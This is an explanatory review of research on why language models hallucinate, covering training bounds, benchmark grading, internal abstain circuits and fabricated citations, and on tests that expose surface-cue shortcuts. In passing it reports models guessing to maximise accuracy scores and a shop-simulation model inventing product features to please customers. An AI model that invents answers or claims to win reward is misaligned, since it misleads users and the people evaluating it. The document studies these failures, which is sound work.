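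A small δ is a weak form of *calibration*. Kalai and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches how often it rains. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimises the loss. If the accepted texts had too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues also cite measurements showing that the GPT-4 base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match became worse after reinforcement learning.

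The proof assumes that every text is either valid or an error and that the training data contains no errors. The version with prompts also assumes that the training prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model later receives. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail.

### Facts that appear only once

Sorting is hard when no pattern connects a question to its answer. A model can learn spelling from regularities in the text, but knowing a thousand birthdays does not help it work out the next one. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound. Each question *c* has one correct answer, which is random and independent of the answers to other questions, and a set *E_c* of wrong answers. "I don't know" counts as valid. A question is a *singleton* if exactly one of the *N* training examples answers it, and the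 singleton rate sr is the number of singletons divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E_c*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where min|*E_c*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

The share of a sample made up of singletons, items that occur exactly once, is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. This method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's log are of species that occur there only once, about a fifth of future sightings should be of species not yet in the log. Similarly, the number of facts that occur only once in a model's training data indicates how many are missing from it.

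Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact bound is somewhat lower, at 18.9% with δ at 0 and a billion training examples, and only 7.7% with a million. They also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear exactly once), so the lower bound is nearly tight for large training sets. They report that a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the relationship.

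This explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. It also means that developers cannot solve the problem just by removing falsehoods from the data and adding examples of "I don't know", because the bound holds even after both changes.

Other errors occur because the model is badly suited to the task. Trigram models, from the 1980s, predicted each word from only the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" in both cases. It therefore has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and it will be wrong at least half the time if both prompts are equally common. Newer models can also be badly suited to a task. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. It receives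 the word in pieces such as D/EEP/SEE/K rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### What graders reward

After pretraining, developers could train a model to decline whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading rewards guessing instead. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess made with 60% confidence scores 0.6 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Even a guess made with 1% confidence scores higher on average than declining.

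They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores 0. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The 60% guess is then worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. (The 2025 version prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

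| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score of a 60% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful answer gets 3 or 4 and a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An invented answer may therefore score higher than "I don't know" on WildBench too.

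Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three rows below are Kalai and colleagues' measurements, and the last two follow from them.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 57% | 79% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 97% |

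A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower before because it declined questions, some of which it would have guessed correctly.

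A report could call any of the last three percentages for wrong answers the "hallucination rate". The last row measures guessing most directly, because it gives the share of a model's failures in which it answered instead of declining. It does not show how often a user will get a false answer. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other five scores 100% on this measure, but only 5% of its answers are false.

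Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy scores discourage a method that reduces guessing. They had four leading models from 2025 answer every SimpleQA question twice, and each model declined to answer if it judged its two answers inconsistent. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% but lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the questions stated a scoring rule that penalized wrong answers, the method improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

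However, stating the rule was not enough by itself. Without the consistency check, all four models were still overconfident when told the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The scoring argument shows which behaviour the tests reward, but not how much of a model's guessing they cause. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most questions even though most tests penalise this, so developers can train against the incentive if they accept a lower score. Other rewards can also lead a model to invent answers. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, training for customer satisfaction made a model claim product features it had no information about. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that obeys a threshold in a test might still guess in an ordinary conversation.

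### Answering and declining inside the model

Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its models declines to answer by default, and that internal features which respond to familiar names suppress this refusal. A feature is a pattern of activity in the network that responds to a particular thing. Ferrando and colleagues found related features for known and unknown names. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact requested, such as the birthday of a moderately well-known researcher, these features may still suppress the refusal.

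Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, asked why a model still answers a question when there are signs inside the model that the question is unanswerable. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no known answer, and others came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the necessary information.

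The margin is the highest score of any token that would begin an answer minus the highest score of any token that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know", measured just before the model produced its first token. It is positive when the answer token scores higher. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with an average score of 0.811, where 0.5 is chance. It still favoured answering on 11% of the unanswerable questions in the best model and 41% in the worst. The models had information that the question was unanswerable, but in these cases it did not change the outcome.

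To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues fitted an adjustable gate to each attention head and each MLP sublayer, the two main kinds of component in a layer. They left the rest of the model unchanged and adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. The circuit consisted of the components whose gates resisted this pressure, which made up 5.2% of the components in the median model.

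The components that favour answering were mostly in earlier layers, and those that favour declining were mostly in later ones. The margin in favour of answering rose through roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether the model went on to answer wrongly or rightly decline. Late components then pulled the margin below zero when the model declined, but their effect was too weak or too late when it answered wrongly.

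Amplifying the late components by up to a factor of three reduced false answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but increased false refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the components that favour answering did the opposite, reducing false refusals to 21.0% and increasing false answers to 41.8%. Both interventions reduced one kind of error by increasing the other. However, the models' decisions left some of the information in the circuit's activity unused. A small classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on this activity was correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin alone, and it reduced false refusals to 12.7%.

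These components' roles are less clear than their labels suggest. Removing the components that supposedly favour answering turned 31.7% of refusals into answers but only 3.4% of answers into refusals. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, so it does not directly cover the invented birthdays.

Much stronger models show a similar gap between what they can judge and what they tell the user. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether anyone had studied them. When asked for a judgement, GPT-6-Astra correctly classed 98% as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. All six leading systems had gaps of 30 to 90 percentage points. Across 22 models, the more capable ones tended to judge more accurately but also to have larger gaps. The difficulty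 was specific to telling the user that an answer does not exist, since models given papers that did answer a question reported this correctly in 88–100% of ordinary answers.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that every language model must hallucinate, whatever its size or training. Their first proof uses Georg Cantor's *diagonal argument*. They make a numbered list of all possible models and another of all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model that a developer could build is on the list, so each gets at least one question wrong.

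They then claim to extend this to infinitely many errors per model, but their construction fails because the formula that selects a model for question *k* always selects model *k*, so each model is again contradicted only once. A sequence that keeps returning to every model, such as 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, would easily fix this. The larger weakness is that the "truth" in this proof is an artificial function built to disagree with the models. The proof shows that no model can be right under every conceivable set of facts, but it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about the facts of this world.

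Their second proof concerns a real problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every program and input. If a model made only finitely many mistakes on this task, a programmer could put the correct answers to those cases in a table and use the model for everything else. Together, the table and the model would solve a problem that Turing proved unsolvable, so the model must make infinitely many mistakes.

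This proof allows the model to answer only "stops" or "does not stop". Mohsin and colleagues recognise that a model could refuse to answer, but they treat refusal as incompleteness, a different kind of failure. In the diagonal argument, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination because it differs from the correct answer. Both proofs show that no model can know everything, which OpenAI does not dispute. If hallucination means presenting something false or unsupported as fact, they do not show that it is inevitable.

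In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. They describe a simple program that would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Their bound allows for this. If a model says "I don't know" with certainty where the training text gives an answer, the measure of miscalibration, δ, is close to 1 and the lower bound on errors falls to zero or below. A model that never errs therefore has to depart from the distribution of its training text, as later training can make it do. For this reason, they regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models, and strictly only for those that are well calibrated.

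The reply is correct in principle, but the database program is a poor substitute for an assistant. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues, which shows that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. To abstain correctly, a model must also detect when it lacks the answer. The models in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments did this imperfectly, so reducing false answers increased false refusals. Developers can make hallucinations as rare as they want by making the model decline more often, but a useful general assistant will probably always produce some.

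### Fabricated citations

Scholarly references are a good test of these explanations because their fixed format is easy to imitate and anyone can check whether the cited work exists. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports that they found 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated.

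Naser ran a much larger audit on ten newer models, without web search. The models produced 69,557 citations in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser looked up each citation in three databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100, weighting the title 60% and authors and year 20% each. Citations that scored below 80 counted as hallucinated. By this measure, hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

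These figures are almost certainly too high. Naser had a model with web access check 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, and it classified 71 as real papers. If these near matches count as real, the range falls to 9.3–23.8%, and the overall rate falls from 41.7% to 17.4%. The apparent decline in quality from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 shrinks from 8 percentage points to less than 4.

The pooled rates also seem to include an easier task, choosing papers from a list in the prompt. When models had to recall papers from memory, the strict rates were higher, at 55.0% for requests for influential work and 74.1% for recent work. This is consistent with the argument about rare facts, since recent papers have had less time to appear repeatedly in the training data. The strict rates by field also fit this argument, at 26.6% for AI papers, which are abundant online, and 50.1% for structural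 engineering papers.

The instructions may also have encouraged guessing. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A model with only five such papers to cite had to break one of the instructions. The two GPT-5 models gave about half as many citations as the others and had the lowest strict rates, which suggests they tended to give a shorter list rather than fill the quota.

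Naser found that models produced no citations in 3,030 answers when the prompts explicitly told them not to cite anything, and concludes that citation hallucination is "induced, not intrinsic". The result shows that the models followed this instruction, but not what they would do if the prompt did not mention citations.

The singleton argument does not easily explain fabricated references. Kalai and colleagues note that academics publicise their work, so a paper's title tends to appear on web pages, in CVs and in many reference lists. Few papers should therefore be singletons, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. This does not contradict their bound, which is only a lower limit, and they suggest that a neural network stores such records less reliably than a database does. Naser's results fit this suggestion. Of the citations that failed the strict test, 58.3% were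 near matches of the kind that usually turned out to be real, another 31% resembled corrupted versions of real titles, and only 6% had no detectable resemblance to any paper in the databases. The model seems most often to have learned part of the record and filled in the rest.

Many invented references end up in the scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections: the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and a sample of journal articles from PubMed Central. They searched for each title in large bibliographic databases and then on Google Scholar. Some titles had always failed to match, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, and this share was stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase since then to language models. By August 2025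 the excess had reached the following levels:

| Collection | Excess of references with no matching title |
|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% |
| SSRN | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% |

On this basis they estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, assuming that trends up to August continued through December. The percentages are far below those in Naser's audit because they cover all references in all papers, including references that people found and checked themselves. The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, and few papers had mostly invented references.

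There is good circumstantial evidence that language models produced the invented references, though the method cannot show this for any particular one. Subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates of invented references, with a correlation of 0.44. Real researchers whose names appeared with invented titles had on average 58.3% more citations than the researchers in comparable real references. A model would produce this pattern if it completed references with names that appear often in the field.

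Reviewers and moderators caught only some of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in journals. In the published versions, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

The true number may be higher, partly because Zhao and colleagues, in their final check, accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains that Google Scholar creates a stub record for a cited work even when it cannot find the work. If several authors copy the same invented reference, it gains a record and a citation count. Tay adds that AI systems with web search can mistake such records for evidence that the paper exists.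 So although search reduces fabrication from memory, it can also lead these systems to repeat references that were invented earlier.

Auditing titles also misses errors in what an author says about a real paper. In Zyskind's test, models made open research questions sound partly studied by overstating what related papers had established. When asked separately to check those papers' full texts, the models identified most of their overstatements.

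## How can a test show that a model matches words instead of reading for meaning?

One answer rarely shows whether a model used the meaning of a passage or only its wording, because both usually lead to the same answer. To find out, researchers look for a surface cue that normally points to the right answer, then write questions where it points to a wrong one. A model that depends on the cue will get these questions wrong, usually in a predictable way.

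### Shortcut learning and the cue gap

Models come to rely on surface cues through *shortcut learning*. If a simple rule gives the right output for most training examples, training puts little pressure on the model to learn the more general rule its developers intended. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents*, compare this to people who find a quick way to solve a problem without studying what lies behind it, drawing partly on a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues. An ordinary test will not expose the shortcut if its questions come from the same source as the training data, because the same cues work there too.

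The *cue gap* measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a cue:

cue gap = accuracy when the cue agrees with the right answer − accuracy when it disagrees.

Suppose a test uses 200 short clinical notes and asks whether each patient has diabetes. The cue is again the word "no" shortly before "diabetes", which suggests that the patient doesn't have the disease. If the cue is absent, that suggests the patient does. The cue is right in 100 notes, such as "No history of diabetes" and "Diabetes since 2009", and wrong in the other 100, such as "No change in her diabetes since March" and "Diabetes ruled out in May". Half the patients in each set have diabetes, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both sets and has a cue gap of zero.

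The results below are invented. The last column gives each model's score on ordinary notes if the cue is right in 95% of them.

| Model | Cue agrees | Cue disagrees | Cue gap | Ordinary notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 38% | 60 points | 95.0% |
| B | 90% | 86% | 4 points | 89.8% |
| C | 55% | 53% | 2 points | 54.9% |

A hospital that tested only on ordinary notes would choose model A, which gets only 38% of the misleading notes right. Guessing would get about 50% right, so something must be pushing the model towards the wrong answer. Model C has the smallest gap, but only because it is close to guessing on both sets. The gap is therefore informative only alongside the two accuracies.

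### Distracting sentences

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) used this approach on SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph, often from the sentence that shares the most words with the question. One paragraph says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. A program called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway" when asked to name the quarterback who was 38 in that game. When Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

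Software wrote the first drafts of these sentences. It replaced names, numbers and other key words in the question, chose a false answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the right answer. For each question, the main test used whichever approved sentence harmed the program's answer most. The average score of 16 programs fell from 75.4% to 36.4%, a cue gap of 39 points. (The score is F1, calculated here from the words that the program's answer shares with the correct one.)

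Ambiguity explains little of this drop. When Jia and Liang added one approved sentence, chosen at random, people's scores fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%. When the added sentence made one of the four main programs fail, the program's wrong answer came from that sentence 96.6% of the time. If the extra text had only disrupted the programs in a general way, more of their wrong answers would have come from the rest of the paragraph.

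The test searched for the sentence that lowered scores the most, so the 39 points do not estimate how often such programs fail on ordinary documents. The strongest version of BiDAF scored 34.2% with that sentence and 46.9% with a random one.

Jia and Liang also trained BiDAF on paragraphs with added sentences, which raised its score on the distracting test from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used a different set of false answers, the score dropped to 39.2%. The program seemed to have learned new shortcuts, ignoring the last sentence and rejecting familiar false answers such as "Jeff Dean".

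Large language models do well on ordinary SQuAD questions. In *SCOP*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to identify the sentence that supported the answer to each of 479 questions from a later version of SQuAD. All four chose the right sentence at least 97% of the time. However, the researchers had kept only questions whose supporting sentence closely resembled the question and answer, as measured by a similarity program. Resemblance therefore pointed to the right sentence, and the high scores do not show what the models would do if it pointed to a wrong one.

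Distracting text can still cause problems in long documents. *UNREAL* (2026) gave models the passage with the answer along with either random passages or passages that a search method had retrieved for the question. The retrieved passages lowered scores more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew with the number of passages.

### Answering with part of the input missing

Another way to find surface cues is to remove the text that a task is supposed to depend on. If a program still does well, the remaining text must contain clues to the answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tried this on SNLI, a test of entailment. Its creators had shown crowd workers a sentence, usually a photo caption, and asked for three new sentences: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be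 false. For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", they wrote:

- **True:** "There are at least three people on a loading dock."
- **Possibly true:** "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family."
- **False:** "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the new sentences without the captions. It chose the right label for 67.0% of them. Always choosing the most common label would have been right for 34.3%.

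The clues came from the workers' habits. To write a false sentence, many added a negation or said that someone was sleeping. The word "cat" was a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. To write a sentence that might be true, workers often added a reason or purpose, which made the sentence longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example of a true sentence contained "animals" and "outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the best clues that a sentence was true.

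The 67% score shows that SNLI contains surface cues, but not that stronger programs use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the questions into an easy set, which the simple classifier had answered correctly, and a hard set, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading programs, which had access to the captions, scored 93.4% on the easy set and 72.7% on the hard set. The researchers conclude that such programs rely heavily on the cues. The programs must have used other information too, because the classifier's cues gave the wrong label for every question in the hard set. The sets also contain different sentences, so part of the difference in scores may come from questions that are difficult for other reasons.

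Deleting the easy questions may not solve the problem. If a developer removes every false sentence containing "no", the remaining sentences with "no" will mostly be true or possibly true, so the word becomes a cue for those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing each cue across the labels, as in the diabetes example.

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) did similar experiments on reading tests, training programs on data in which they had replaced either the questions or the passages with unrelated material. In the Children's Book Test, a program reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next one. When the word was a verb, a program without the real story got 55.7% right, and the same kind of program with the story got 52.5%. Evidently the sentence around the gap gave enough information and the rest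 of the story did not help.

SQuAD did much better in these experiments. A leading program's F1 score fell from 79.1% to 4.0% without the real passages and to 14.8% without the real questions. Yet Jia and Liang's distracting sentences had cut scores on this same test by half. A program needs both the question and the passage to match words between them, so removing either one cannot show whether the program does more than match words.

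Reading exams for people can have the same fault. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) uses "zero comprehension" for cases where a candidate can work out the answer from world knowledge without the passage, and "partial comprehension" for cases where a small part of the passage is enough.

Large language models can draw on much more learned knowledge. Before testing whether models used the right evidence, Xiao and colleagues removed questions that Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o seemed able to answer without the document. This eliminated 33,827 of 37,023 questions, or 91%. The figure may overstate what the models knew, because for many questions the researchers showed each model the correct answer, asked whether that answer was right, and dropped the question if either model said yes. A model that tends to agree would say yes to some questions it could not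 have answered on its own.

### Word overlap in inference

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected more specifically that programs judged whether one sentence entailed another by checking whether the second reused words from the first. They built a test called HANS, which has 30,000 sentence pairs covering three versions of this shortcut. Each version gives the right answer for half of its pairs. The table shows the results for BERT, a 2018 Google language model that McCoy and colleagues had trained further on MNLI, another collection of entailment questions.

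| The shortcut assumes a sentence entails | Example where this is wrong | Cue agrees | Cue disagrees | Cue gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% | 79 points |
| Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% | 95 points |
| Any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% | 82 points |

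BERT scored 84% on MNLI itself, where the word-overlap shortcut usually works. In the MNLI training data, 2,158 examples supported this shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. A model could get some of those 261 right by using another shortcut, such as treating a "not" in the first sentence as a sign of contradiction.

To rule out other explanations, McCoy and colleagues chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or object of each verb, so a program could not use plausibility to tell which was which. They also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each construction tested, so unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the errors. Earlier research had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects in other tasks, but it got 0% on pairs that swapped them, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues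 infer that BERT probably had the grammatical information but had not learned from MNLI to use it to judge entailment.

The sentences were also hard for people. Crowd workers averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers scored about the same when the first sentence entailed the second (75%) as when it did not (77%). The difficulty lowered their accuracy on both kinds of pair, whereas BERT got nearly all pairs of one kind wrong.

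Unlike the balanced diabetes test, HANS has a cue that always suggests "yes", because the second sentence in each pair always reuses words from the first. A program that answered "yes" to everything would have a cue gap of 100 points without checking for overlap. BERT's score on MNLI shows that it did not do this in general, but it might have leaned towards "yes" on the unusual sentences in HANS. To rule this out, the test would also need pairs with little word overlap.

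When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples of the same types to the training data, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS. They then left some sentence types out of training to test whether BERT could handle types it hadn't seen. In one run they withheld passive sentences for which the right answer was "no", and in another they withheld those for which it was "yes". Both times, BERT got 0% on the withheld sentences. It had apparently learned that passive sentences always get whichever answer they had in training. BERT did better on other withheld types. On a separate set of comparisons, its accuracy on misleading pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short comparisons, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

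Some evidence suggests that later models use similar shortcuts. Yuan and colleagues cite 2024 research by Yuan and others, who found that large language models relied on all three HANS shortcuts as well as cues from negation, position and style. In their own experiment, a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, studied English grammar for a simulated year. Its monthly tests included "trap questions" that resembled its practice questions but had different answers. In one, the right answer had changed from "broken" to "breaking", but the model still answered "broken". A version instructed to act as a deep learner chose "breaking", so the failure was not simply a lack of grammatical knowledge.

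### Questions that share no words with the evidence

The usual test of reading in long documents is the *needle in a haystack*. Researchers hide a sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and ask a question that the sentence answers. If the question repeats words from the needle, a model can find the needle by matching those words. *NoLiMa* (2025), a test by Modarressi and colleagues, minimizes this overlap. In one example, the needle says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

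GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and it was one of the better models. *NoLiMa* reports that 11 models fell below half their short-text scores at that length. The high scores on short texts show that the models usually knew the necessary facts and could make the connection, so the longer text must have interfered with finding the needle, making the connection, or both. Newer models such as GPT-4.1 did better, but their scores also began to fall at lengths far below what their developers advertised.

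Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to *attention*, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when computing the next one. They argue that attention has more difficulty finding the relevant sentence in a long text when no matching words point to it. But length may also cause errors for other reasons. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, became less reliable as inputs grew longer, even on simple tasks. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that longer inputs hurt performance even when a model finds the right information.

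To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare questions with and without shared words at the same lengths. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) allows a rough comparison because it tested two small open models on both NoLiMa and QA-1, a question-answering task that does not exclude shared words.

| Model | Test | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Share of score kept |
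|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QA-1 | 86.4% | 77.0% | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B | QA-1 | 85.2% | 75.4% | 88% |

Both models lost just over a tenth of their score on QA-1 and more than half on NoLiMa, so length alone seems unlikely to explain the NoLiMa results. But the two tasks differ in other ways, and NoLiMa was already much harder for these models at 4,000 tokens, so the table cannot show how much of the loss comes from the missing word overlap.

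A wrong answer on NoLiMa also does not show whether the model missed the needle or found it but failed to make the connection. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) separates the two by requiring models to cite the needle as well as answer the question. If a model cites the right sentence but answers incorrectly, it found the evidence but failed to use it. The paper's title names retrieval, or finding the needle, as the bottleneck.

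Another version of this test adds a second needle that contradicts common knowledge. In an invented example, the text might say that the Semper Opera House is in Lisbon. When asked who, according to the text, has been to Lisbon, a model will name the character if it uses the text but will find no one if it relies on its learned knowledge. The original NoLiMa questions cannot check whether a model follows the text over its learned knowledge, because they depend on that knowledge to connect the opera house with Dresden.

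### Right answers with the wrong support

SCOP, a test by Xiao and colleagues, checks whether models reach correct answers through faulty reading. In one example, the first sentence of a document says that Thomas Nabbes wrote the play *Hannibal and Scipio*, and the fifth says that Thomas was educated at Exeter College. The question asks where the play's author was educated. A careful reader needs both sentences, but a model could find "Exeter College" just by looking for the words "educated at".

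SCOP therefore asks for the supporting sentences as well as the answer. Xiao and colleagues report how often the answer was right but the supporting sentences were wrong:

| Model | One supporting sentence needed | Several needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.5% | 19.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.8% | 12.8% |

A test that checked only the answers would have given the models full credit in all these cases. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models resort to shortcuts when they cannot find all the evidence. When the researchers gave the models the correct supporting sentences, the answers of all four improved.

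Some of the mismatches probably have other causes. SCOP requires the model to list exactly the expected sentences, so a model that finds both relevant sentences but adds a harmless third one fails. The expected lists may also contain mistakes, because software selected or filtered much of the data. When three people checked a sample of 50 items from each dataset, they unanimously accepted only 81% as valid.

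A more basic limit is that the model's list of sentences is part of its output, not a record of how it reached its answer. A model might find "Exeter College" by matching words and then pick sentences that support it, or use the right sentences and list them incorrectly. Changing the evidence would be a more direct test. If the fifth sentence named a different college, a model that used it should change its answer. If a distracting sentence said that Nabbes's father was educated at Oxford, the answer should stay the same.

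### Tests that models have seen before

A high score may also mean that the model's training data included the test. The first needle-in-a-haystack test appeared in 2023, before the release of most models now tested with it. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) therefore uses a new random string as the "magic word" in each needle and asks the model what the magic word is. The model cannot have memorised this string and has to find it in the text. But it may still have learned the test's format, and the question repeats the phrase "magic word" from the needle. Success shows that the model can find a sentence by its wording, which NoLiMa tries to rule out.

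HANS has a similar problem because its templates are published. A developer could use them to generate millions of training sentences, and a model trained on these might do well on new sentences from the same templates while still relying on a shortcut. Replacing "doctor" and "actor" with other nouns would not reveal the shortcut. Researchers have to change the type of sentence or the position of the cue, as McCoy and colleagues did by withholding passives and Jia and Liang did by moving the distracting sentence to the start.

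## Do current models still match surface patterns?

Most of the failures described so far come from models that few people still use. To find out which failures survive, Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the original tests on 20 models, which eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date, read off its value at the end of September 2026, and compared it with the original paper:

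*e* = fitted effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper.

An *e* of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was originally, and 0 means it is gone. Queen and Zou call a finding *expired* if *e* is a fifth or less. For example, if a paper found that an irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by 40 points, the finding would expire once the trend line fell to 8 points.

| Class | Findings | Share | Examples |
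|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other number bases, missing facts in the middle of a long text, giving up a right answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | The reversal curse, errors on two-hop questions, losing track of instructions over several turns |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
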